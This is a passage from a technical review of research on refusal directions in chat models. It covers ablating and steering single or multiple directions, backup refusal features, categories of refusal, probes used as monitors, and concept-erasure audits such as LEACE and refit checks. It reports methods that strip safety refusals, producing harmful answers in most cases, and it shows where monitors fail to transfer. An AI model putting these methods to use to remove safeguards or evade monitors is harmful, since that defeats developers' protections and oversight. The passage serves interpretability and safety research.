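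Other small directions responded to features of the prompt that are not harmful in themselves. One responded to words that signal a hypothetical or fictional setting, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. The researchers traced how much each direction in a middle layer contributed to the dominant direction in a later layer. The middle layer's dominant direction had a relevance score of 0.517, the role-play direction 0.094, and the fiction direction −0.108. The negative score means that a fictional setting made refusal less likely.

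These results suggest that several signals feed into one. Removing a signal that matters for only one type of jailbreak can leave the other types unaffected, while removing the combined signal affects them all. But the evidence for a single combined signal is weaker than it looks, because Pan and colleagues' formula for removing a direction subtracts a multiple of it, which is closer to steering than to ablation. Steering with one vector can switch off two separate detectors, as example B showed.

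The method also finds only what the extra training changed. Pan and colleagues point out that the model may already have recognised harmful content, in which case training would not need to alter those features. The dominant direction therefore may not be the one that controlled refusal in the original model. Pan and colleagues also expect more varied training data to produce more directions.

### When one direction is enough

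Wang and colleagues asked how many directions someone needs in order to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest dimension t of a subspace that controls it reliably. Two conditions identify t. Up to t, each added dimension should improve control or at least not weaken it, and beyond t, further dimensions should bring little or no improvement. If S(k) is the success rate with k dimensions, this means

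S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

An answer counts as a success only if the behaviour changes as intended and the text remains coherent, whether the directions are added or ablated. Without the coherence requirement, an ablation that reduced the model to gibberish would count as removing refusal.

The researchers tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They built each subspace from the differences between activations on 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, using three standard methods of summarising data. One method, k-means clustering, gives the difference-in-means direction when there is one cluster.

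One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models, and adding more helped little. This was also true when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen, ablating three or five dimensions made the answers less coherent and lowered the success rate, so the Qwen results don't clearly show whether control levels off as dimensions are added. Five dimensions were not enough, however, to control refusals unrelated to safety.

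Different methods also produced different directions that worked. All three methods succeeded in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. This method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless activations before finding the directions of greatest variation. It can therefore miss what all harmful requests have in common, so its success in Qwen is more surprising than its failure in Llama.

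The ablation tests show that one direction controls most refusals of ordinary harmful requests in these two models, but they could have missed a second detector for a rare kind of harm. Each test used 50 harmful requests, with three answers per request. If a second detector handled 2% of harmful requests, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Even if the sample contained one, the success rate would fall by only two percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

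### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Models | Source of the directions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Optimisation for their effect on refusal | Cones of up to five dimensions, with weaker directions as the dimension grows |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after extra safety training | Changes in activations caused by the training | One direction controls refusal, and a smaller one affects a single type of jailbreak |
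| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Differences between harmful and harmless requests | One direction is enough, and several different ones work |

The dimension of a cone is the number of perpendicular directions that can each control refusal, while steering dimensionality is the number needed to control it. Example A has a four-dimensional cone and a steering dimensionality of one. A large cone is therefore no reason to expect that ablating a single direction will fail. Refusal is fragile when the cone is large, because there are many directions to choose from and any one of them is enough. For a developer who wants to protect refusal, this is worse than having only one such direction, since making the model robust to the loss of one may leave it vulnerable to the loss of another.

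Findings conflict more on the effect of ablating several directions at once. Wang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond one direction, while Wollschläger and colleagues saw success keep rising with more directions. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) also found that removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing one.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured success. Wang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that did not refuse as a success, while Wollschläger and colleagues scored how harmful the answers were. A coherent but useless answer succeeds only on the first measure, so results could level off on that measure while still improving on the second.

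How the directions were chosen also matters. Wang and colleagues took their extra directions from the largest remaining differences between prompts, which could reflect topic or writing style, while Wollschläger and colleagues selected every direction for its effect on refusal. To find out whether the results conflict, someone would have to test both sets of directions on the same model with the same measure of success.

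### Evidence for one score or several detectors

The cones are some evidence against a structure like example B, where a blend of two working directions can fail, because most of the combinations that Wollschläger and colleagues sampled from the lower-dimensional cones worked. However, their search favoured combinations that worked, so it would tend to find a region governed by a shared score if there was one, even in a model that also had other detectors. With success rates of 80% or less, another detector could also be handling some of the remaining requests.

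Cheng and colleagues provide more direct support for a shared mechanism. They found that dissimilar refusal vectors act through largely the same circuits. They also found that the vectors kept most of their effect when about 85% of their coordinates were set to zero in Gemma 2 2B and about 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. The remaining coordinates overlapped more than chance would predict, even though the full vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. Much of the dissimilarity between such vectors therefore seems to lie in coordinates that hardly affect refusal.

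Cheng and colleagues added their vectors at a single layer and did not test representationally independent directions. Tracing the circuits of those directions would be a stronger test. If they also acted through the same circuits, they would probably be different ways of influencing one mechanism. The case for several mechanisms would be much stronger if each direction had its own circuit.

Even a single direction can come from many components of a model. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of four models write the difference-in-means direction into the residual stream. They ablated the direction from the outputs of individual components instead of from the stream itself. Doing this for 28% to 48% of the components in the layers before the usual point of ablation was enough to reproduce 88%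 to 101% of the full effect.

Treating only the remaining components had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, with success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 4B, the rates were 17.8% and 34.6%, which suggests that these models have some redundancy. All the components were writing the same refusal direction, so this redundancy does not mean that the models have several. Ablating the direction from the residual stream removes it whichever component wrote it, but editing only some of the components could leave part of it in place.

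The parts of a model that recognise harm may also be separate from the part that triggers refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal at the end of the chat template. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

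In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 categories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, including weapons and employment scams. The probes' directions were so similar that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their variation. This similarity may partly reflect the training data, because the researchers trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and used ten harmless prompts as a baseline.

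Ablating all 55 directions did not make the model less safe. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 89% to 91%, and ablating only the main direction had the same effect. Shah and colleagues ablated the directions at only five layers, so other layers may have restored the information. Still, a direction that detects harm evidently doesn't have to control refusal, so we can infer little about how many directions control refusal from how many detect harm.

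The best evidence for separate detectors comes from backup features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to search Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of learned features whose ablation stopped the models from refusing. Of the features it found, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter.

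When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of harmful requests that Llama answered fell from about 600 of 861 to 372, and the number that Gemma answered fell from about 280 to 103. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, so they concluded that these features become active when others are ablated and take over their role. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. This ended refusal for none of the requests in Llama and five in Gemma.

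It is less clear what the backup features detect. In Llama, nearly all the backup features that activated did so at the marker that begins the text, and about 31% had descriptions related to punctuation or programming. Forcing them on during harmless requests made Gemma give warnings and, at higher strengths, refuse, but the effect in Llama was much less clear. The backup features might also contribute to the same final score as the features they replace. We can infer little from the number of features, because two autoencoders trained on the same data may share only about 30% of their features.

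Backups also show why representational independence is a flawed test for separate mechanisms. If ablating one detector switches on another, the second becomes more strongly represented, so the two are not representationally independent. A search for independent directions would therefore tend to exclude backups, although they are among the clearest examples of a second detector. The difference-in-means method can miss them too, because it averages activations from the unedited model, where backups are inactive. To find backups, researchers have to ablate the first direction and look for new activity.

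## Other kinds of refusal and other behaviours

Most of the experiments so far estimated a refusal direction from harmful requests and tested it on more harmful requests. Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that leave out essential information, ask about an invented person or assume that the model has a body. A developer who ablates or monitors a direction found on one kind of request needs to know whether it covers the others. In several recent experiments it did not, and the choice of prompts used to estimate the direction mattered a great deal.

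### Directions for eleven categories

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request from four public collections. Six categories concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contained requests that a model cannot properly answer: incomplete requests, questions without a definite answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. The last category came from XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound similar. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, and estimated each direction from 32 requests the model should decline and 32 it should answer.

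Joad and colleagues describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical, but their full results for Gemma range from −0.06 to 0.92. Nearly half of the 55 pairs are above 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were almost the same (0.92), while a general safety direction had a cosine of 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because separate samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines of at least 0.95.

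A cosine of 0.5 between two of these directions is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless requests, and this alone makes them similar. Suppose the mean activations for harmless requests and for two categories of refused request are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then the sides that meet at the harmless corner. The angle between them is 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the two categories are as different from each other as each is from harmless requests.

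### Similar effects under steering

The researchers then steered each model along each direction on 200 test requests, half of which the models had originally refused. Strong steering made the models refuse nearly every request. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for harmful requests and 93% for harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob because each raises both rates together.

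This similarity is partly due to the strong steering, because the directions' effects can't differ much once a model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength in Gemma, the share of harmless requests refused ranged from 47% with the direction for incomplete requests to 100% with the direction for crime. Even at the strength used for the main results, Qwen refused only about half of harmless requests when steered with the direction for incomplete requests.

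The directions differed more in the reasons the steered models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person always produced refusals that cited inability, even for harmful requests. When asked for help with theft, the model replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. The effect was weaker in the other two models, where the same direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

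These differences could reflect the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing them. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts, keeping the topic but changing the likely reason for refusal, and then estimated new directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities increased refusals about inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites towards safety increased safety refusals only slightly, from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no effect. The directions therefore seem to depend partly on the reason for refusal, at least in Gemma.

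Results from sparse autoencoders also suggested some common structure. Joad and colleagues ranked Gemma's learned features by how well they separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, and almost 900 of the top 1,000 were the same in all 11 categories. However, the researchers needed only ten features per category to steer the model, so many of the 1,000 may have little to do with refusal.

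### Ablation and the choice of prompts

The categories differed more after ablation. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety prompts in Gemma, no refusals remained for hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, and at most 15% remained in the other safety categories. But Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories that it could not properly answer. In Llama and Qwen, the rates for those four categories were 11% to 49%. The researchers chose the test requests because Gemma refused them, so the other two models might have answered some of them even before ablation.

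A second experiment seems to contradict this one. The researchers ablated directions estimated from different sets of prompts and measured how many previously refused requests the models then answered:

| Prompts used to estimate the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
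| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Curated set from WildGuardMix | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Three from each category, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions that the model clearly refused, average of five draws | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Short questions, best of five draws | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Ablating the direction estimated from WildGuardMix safety prompts ended only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, so this direction can't be the safety direction that worked well in the first experiment. Joad and colleagues don't identify that earlier direction, but it probably resembled the one from the curated set. Ablating the curated-set direction ended 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals and only 25.0% of its other refusals. The claim that ablating "the safety direction" ends safety refusals therefore applies to one particular direction, and ablating other directions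 estimated from safety prompts may not work.

The paper's main table also includes a direction, described as coming from a mixture of all 11 categories, that ended 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% of refusals in the three models. The detailed results list other sources for these figures. Qwen's 87.1% comes from the curated set, which uses only one dataset, while the figures for Llama and Gemma come from the best of five draws of short questions that the model had clearly refused. Taking three prompts from each category gave much lower averages, from 35.0% to 45.8%, and taking five lowered the average further in all three models.

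Mixing categories still worked better than most single categories, but the reason is unclear. The mixed sets used the same harmless prompts as the curated set, while the single-category sets used others, so the harmless prompts could account for some of the improvement. The Llama figures also call for caution because, according to the detailed results, Llama was tested on requests a Qwen model had refused.

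The choice of prompts can therefore matter as much as the number of directions. In Gemma, two directions estimated with the same method, dataset and number of prompts ended 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals. A researcher who tried only the weaker one might have concluded that refusal in Gemma needs several dimensions. In Qwen, directions from five random draws of the mixed set ended between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals, so one sample of prompts isn't enough to test whether a single direction works.

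Even the best direction did not cover all categories equally. In Gemma, it ended 96.9% of safety refusals but 40.6% of other refusals. The overall figure was 81.1% because about 72% of the test requests concerned safety.

Either a single score or separate detectors could explain why all 11 directions induced refusal in Gemma while ablating most of them removed almost none. If there is a single score, steering along a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to its gradient takes a step only about 1.4 times as long as steering along the gradient itself to raise the score by the same amount, but ablating that direction may remove only about half of the score.

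### Refusal on instruction

A model can also refuse because its prompt tells it to. Wang and colleagues instructed two models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, and tried to control this behaviour with subspaces of up to five dimensions. They built the subspaces by comparing activations at the end of refusing and cooperative answers to the same harmless questions.

In Llama, ablating five dimensions had little effect in any test, even on ordinary harmful requests, where ablating a single safety direction works. In Qwen, it changed some refusals but made the answers much less coherent. Ablating the subspace for safety refusals also did little to stop refusals on instruction, so the two kinds of refusal apparently depend on different parts of the activations.

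Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. Another possible explanation is that their method used activations from the end of an answer, which may show that the model has refused without containing what made it refuse. Ablating that information would not change the decision. The failure of ablating five dimensions is therefore weak evidence that ablating a larger subspace would succeed.

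This fits Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama 2, whose system prompt preserved most refusals after ablation. Such a prompt offers little protection for a model with public weights, because anyone who removes the direction can also delete the prompt.

### Knowledge refusals and abstention

Developers also want models to decline questions they can't answer reliably, so that they make up fewer answers. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these knowledge refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contained a request about something invented, a similar request about something real but sensitive, and a closely matched answerable version of each. For example, the first request might ask for a fictional person's phone number and the second for a private individual's.

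Son and colleagues tested three models, along with versions they had trained further to make both kinds of refusal. Each kind of refusal had its own answerable prompts, so the two directions did not start from the same point, whereas most of Joad and colleagues' directions did. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the midpoint of the two and a remainder. The part along the midpoint had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, but this adds little evidence, since even two perpendicular directions would each have a component of 0.71 along their midpoint.

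Probes trained on safety refusals transferred to knowledge refusals much better than the reverse. They classified 80% to 86% of knowledge prompts correctly, about the same as for safety prompts. Probes trained on knowledge refusals classified about 95% of knowledge prompts correctly but only 58% to 63% of safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on a shared refusal signal. The angle between the two directions can't explain the difference, because it is the same whichever way the transfer runs. The knowledge probe might have learned to recognise invented names, which would not help with safety prompts. Its threshold might also have been wrong for the new prompts, as happened with Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Good transfer from one kind of refusal to another therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will transfer well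 the other way.

Son and colleagues did not ablate their directions, so their results don't show whether removing one kind of refusal would also remove the other. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found a strong side effect of this kind with steering. They studied abstention, where a model declines because it has no reliable answer, and estimated directions from unsolvable maths problems, questions with missing evidence, and questions based on false premises.

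The three directions had cosines of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another. Lim and colleagues found the single direction that best fitted all three. It accounted for 55% to 67% of their combined squared length, compared with 33% if the three had been perpendicular. Adding it made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions from the original datasets and on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a new one. Adding a random direction of the same length made them abstain on at most 13% of the original questions.

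This abstention direction had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.68 with a safety refusal direction. Adding the abstention direction made the models give uncertainty or false premises as reasons for not answering, while adding the safety direction made them cite harm. But when Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction, the models stopped refusing 72% to 100% of a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Harmful answers, which had been at most 3%, rose to 84% in Llama, 36% in Qwen and 94% in Gemma, compared with at most 6% for a random direction.

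In Llama and Gemma, subtracting the abstention direction ended more refusals than subtracting the safety direction at the same strength, even though the abstention direction was estimated without any harmful prompts. A developer who used steering to make a model say "I don't know" less often could therefore weaken its safety refusals by accident.

The overlap between the two directions explains only part of this effect. Removing the overlap from the abstention direction weakened its effect on safety refusals in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama the share of harmful requests not refused fell only from 88% to 87%. The effect also doesn't prove that abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism, because one steering vector can switch off two separate detectors, as in example B.

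Ablation is a better test of whether two behaviours depend on the same direction. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Aaliyan (2026), who ablated the directions for abstention and safety refusal and measured how removing each one affected the other behaviour. The study found that the two behaviours do not depend on the same dominant direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes ambiguous questions in the comparison and finds that the directions for different kinds of abstention are partly shared.

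### Harmfulness and refusal

A direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, because models refuse harmful requests more often. Joad and colleagues separated the two in Gemma by sorting requests according to both their harmfulness and the model's response.

They compared the usual refusal direction, which runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, with two others. The direction from answered to refused harmful requests had an average cosine of 0.47 with the usual direction. The direction from answered to refused harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.10, so the usual direction has little in common with the model's mistaken refusals. However, there were few such refusals to learn from, and a comparison involving another dataset gave a higher cosine of 0.39.

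Studies that intervened on activations also separate harmfulness from refusal. Lim and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found directions for the two at different tokens and used steering to show that they operate independently. Joad and colleagues cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

A jailbreak that suppresses refusal can also lower the score of a monitor on the refusal direction, so a probe for harmfulness would be better at catching it. For removing refusal, the refusal direction is a better target than harmfulness, as Shah and colleagues showed with their 55 harm directions.

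### Asking a question instead of answering

Single directions can also influence behaviours other than refusal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied 100 requests that conflict mildly with a model's values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of them, Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification instead of answering, which the paper calls a "derail".

Jalal-Kamali estimated a difference-in-means direction from half of the requests, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Ablation reduced derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers, respectively. The random ablation changed the wording of more than 80% of the answers, so it was strong enough to affect the model.

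Without steering, the model derailed on 40% of the test requests. Steering lowered this to 0% or raised it to 86%, depending on its sign. But 9 and 5 derailed answers remained after ablation. As with refusal, these could come from a second mechanism or from a slightly inaccurate direction.

The estimation method mattered here too. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. A regression method gave directions that distinguished the two kinds of response about equally well on new requests, but their cosine was only 0.29. A direction can therefore predict a behaviour well and still depend heavily on the sample used to estimate it.

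Because both halves contained the same kind of request, the experiment doesn't show whether the direction also controls clarifying questions in other situations, such as when a user leaves out a detail needed to book a trip.

### Whether an answer is correct

Researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly for another property, answer correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, probes on the full activations reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

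Cho and colleagues tested how many dimensions the probes needed by restricting them to subspaces of different sizes. The probes worked best with two to eight dimensions, depending on the model, but the improvement over one dimension was only 0.02 to 0.07. Larger subspaces worked less well. The researchers attribute this decline to noise, since a probe with few labelled examples can fit accidental patterns in the extra dimensions.

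They also swapped part of the activation between correct and incorrect answers and checked whether the predicted correctness changed. In the five models tested, the swap worked best with one to five dimensions. Erasing a single direction reduced detection to chance. This does not show that correctness has only one dimension, because removing one well-chosen direction can stop any linear probe from telling two classes apart.

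Detecting correctness was much easier than changing it. In Qwen2 7B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, but steering along its direction changed the error rate by only 9.1 percentage points, from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. A monitor can therefore work well on a direction that gives little control over the behaviour.

The probes also failed on other kinds of questions. Cho and colleagues applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to three other datasets in eight models, and the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA, with a cosine of 0.08.

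A monitor that has to cover several datasets may therefore need more dimensions than were found on any one of them. For example, if five datasets each had a single direction, all at right angles to one another, covering them together would take five dimensions.

In this case, however, more varied training data considerably improved the probes' results without extra dimensions. Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on one left out of training, still using five dimensions. The average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 in the three GPT-2 models. The largest gain was in Mistral 7B, from 0.39 to 0.81.

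## Checking whether an ablation removed the information

Most of the experiments described so far measured what a model does after an ablation. A developer who wants to make a stronger claim, for instance that an edited model no longer represents a concept at all, needs a separate audit. The auditor ablates the direction and trains a new probe on the ablated activations (the refit check). If the new probe still works, the auditor removes further directions until new probes fail, and compares the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same dimension. The auditor interprets the model's behaviour only after this comparison. Researchers developed these steps over several years, starting with attempts to remove gender from word vectors.

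### From word embeddings to repeated projection

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs like "he" and "she" to identify a gender direction in these embeddings, then projected it out of words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) credits this problem with motivating the field now known as concept erasure.

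In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias had survived the projection. The neutral words no longer had a component along the gender direction, but words with similar gender stereotypes were still close together, and a classifier could use the remaining coordinates to tell which words had originally had a male or female bias. Measuring the component along the gender direction again could not have revealed this, because the projection had set it to zero.

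One response was iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats this on what is left until no new probe does better than chance. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) then applied this erasure inside a running language model and measured how its predictions changed, a method they called amnesic probing.

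Repeated projection can remove much more than the concept. *LEACE* (2023), a paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues, repeated an amnesic probing experiment on BERT, an early language model with 768 numbers in each activation. The concept was part of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, but a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. The paper's own method removed only 17 dimensions, and afterward a linear probe could do no better than that guess.

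The choice of method also changed the conclusion. The damage to BERT's predictions was greatest about halfway through the model with iterative projection, but near the end with the smaller edit. Iterative projection had deleted nearly half of each activation, so Belrose and colleagues argue that its effect is hard to attribute to part of speech.

### Why equal means block linear probes

The new method, LEACE, is based on the fact that linear probes can learn nothing about a concept if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

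A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, so its average score over a class with mean μ is w·μ + b. If all the classes have the same mean, they also have the same average score, whatever w and b are. The usual training losses are convex, so within each class the average loss is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality). No linear probe can therefore have a lower loss than the best constant score when the class means are equal. If two means differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has a lower loss than the best constant.

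LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. With two classes, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ [c·(h − μ)] / (c·δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and c is the direction of the best least-squares probe. The edit moves each activation along the difference in means, but the probe direction determines how far. Ordinary ablation uses one direction for both purposes.

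Some classifiers can still separate two classes whose means are equal. Suppose harmless requests all have a component of 0 along some direction, while nine out of ten harmful ones have a component of 1 and the tenth has −9. Both means are 0, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a threshold of 0.5 set by hand would catch 90% of the harmful requests with no false alarms, and a nonlinear classifier that ignored the component's sign would catch them all.

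Nonlinear recovery is common in practice. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to three datasets and trained small neural networks to recover the erased concept:

| Concept and data | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of words | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Gender in short biographies | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
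| Race, inferred from dialect, in tweets | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

Even a perfect linear erasure therefore lowered these networks' scores by less than four percentage points. The word data consisted of words chosen for their large or near-zero components along a gender direction, so the result in the first row closely resembles Gonen and Goldberg's finding.

Stronger erasure is possible, but it can remove other useful information too. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a projection to match the classes' whole distributions, instead of only their means. It brought gender recovery from the biographies down to 55.9%, but it had to reduce the 768 dimensions to 150, and the accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. A different kind of classifier might also recover more gender information than theirs did. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block all nonlinear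 classifiers while preserving the rest of the activation, because a network could in principle store a concept in something like encrypted form.

Even an ideal method must lose some information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that perfect erasure can keep at most the information in the representation that the concept does not determine. For example, if there are four equally common representations, two for each value of a concept, identifying one of the four takes two bits. The concept accounts for one of those bits, so an edit that hides the concept completely can keep at most one bit. Merging each representation of the first value with a different representation of the second keeps exactly one bit. The bound applies when the set of representations is finite and each representation belongs to only one value of the concept.

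### The best direction for a probe can be the wrong one to remove

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, analyse a family of examples in which the best direction for reading a concept is a poor one for removing it. In the simplest case, S and N are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the label is the sign of S, and the activation is

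X = (S + N, N)

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S, so a probe with weights (1, −1) classifies every activation correctly. Projecting out that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to (S + N) + N = S + 2N. This is mostly noise, but it still depends on S. Its correlation with S is 1/√5, and for normal variables the probability that the two have the same sign is

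½ + arcsin(1/√5)/π ≈ 0.648

A refitted probe therefore gets about 65% of the labels right, although the ablation removed the direction of a perfect classifier.

By contrast, the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), because N has the same average for both labels and the class means differ only in the first coordinate. It is a mediocre probe, with 75% accuracy. But projecting it out leaves (0, N), which is independent of the label, so every classifier falls to chance, including nonlinear ones.

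LEACE also reduces every classifier to chance here. In its formula, δ points along (1, 0) and c along (1, −1), so LEACE subtracts exactly S from the first coordinate and leaves (N, N). The average squared change is 1. Projecting out the difference in means also deletes the noise in the first coordinate, so it makes a larger average squared change of 2.

An auditor who ablates the direction of a trained probe should therefore expect some information to remain. Ablating the difference in means avoids this problem only if the estimated means are accurate. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,024-dimensional random data in which the label depended on a single coordinate. After they removed a difference in means estimated from 100 samples, a new probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. With 8,000 samples, the AUROC fell to 0.572. Small errors in each coordinate add up over that many dimensions, so the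 estimate from 100 samples would have a cosine of only about 0.24 with the true direction, compared with 0.91 for 8,000 samples.

Many studies of refusal use small samples. Joad and colleagues estimated each direction from only 64 prompts. Separate samples gave very similar directions, though, so the error was probably much smaller than in the random data.

### Ablating the direction and refitting a probe

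The first step of the audit is to check that the component along the direction is zero at the exact place where the probe reads the activation. An ablation can fail this check without any visible error. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that software for some models returns a layer's output and the running residual stream separately, so an experimenter can easily probe one vector and edit another. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the stored vector differed from the true residual stream by 31% of its length in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end.

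The direction should also carry a reasonable share of the activations' variance. Probes often work on rescaled coordinates, and converting their weights back to the original coordinates can produce a direction along which activations hardly vary. In one pretrained Mamba model, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which does not show whether the model needed the concept.

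Next, the auditor runs a refit check by training a new probe from scratch on the ablated activations and comparing its accuracy with the original probe's. If the accuracy recovers, the ablation removed only one way of reading the concept, and the activations still encode it.

Jiang ran this check on small models trained for three tasks with known answers. The tasks were to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even (parity), combine a series of permutations, and count how deeply brackets were nested. Five model designs, including transformers and Mamba, were each trained four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs. After one direction was removed, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 runs. The two exceptions were both Mamba models trained on parity, and only one showed a substantial loss of accuracy.

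Jiang explains the result with a concept that a model has written down twice. Let y be a label of 0 or 1, and let the activation be

h = (y, y)

Suppose the original probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the original probe fails, but a refitted probe recovers y exactly from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y remained available in the second coordinate.

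Both patterns occurred in the trained models. On bracket counting, ablating one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, although refitted probes still recovered the depth. On the other two tasks, Jiang reports losses between 0.0% and 4.9%. For parity, however, an appendix lists larger losses in a related experiment, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The size of the single-direction effect is therefore uncertain, but the refit results don't depend on it.

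The new probe should be trained on different samples from those used to estimate the difference in means. Ablation makes the means of the estimation samples exactly equal, so a probe trained on those samples fails by construction. Jin and colleagues therefore used separate samples to estimate the edit, train the new probe and test it. A linear probe also can't detect nonlinear traces, so an auditor who wants to claim that the information is gone should refit nonlinear probes as well.

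### Removing further directions

If the refitted probe works, the auditor can continue with iterative projection or use LEACE. If a probe still beats chance when the auditor runs out of directions to remove, the erasure is only partial, and any report of it should include the last probe's accuracy.

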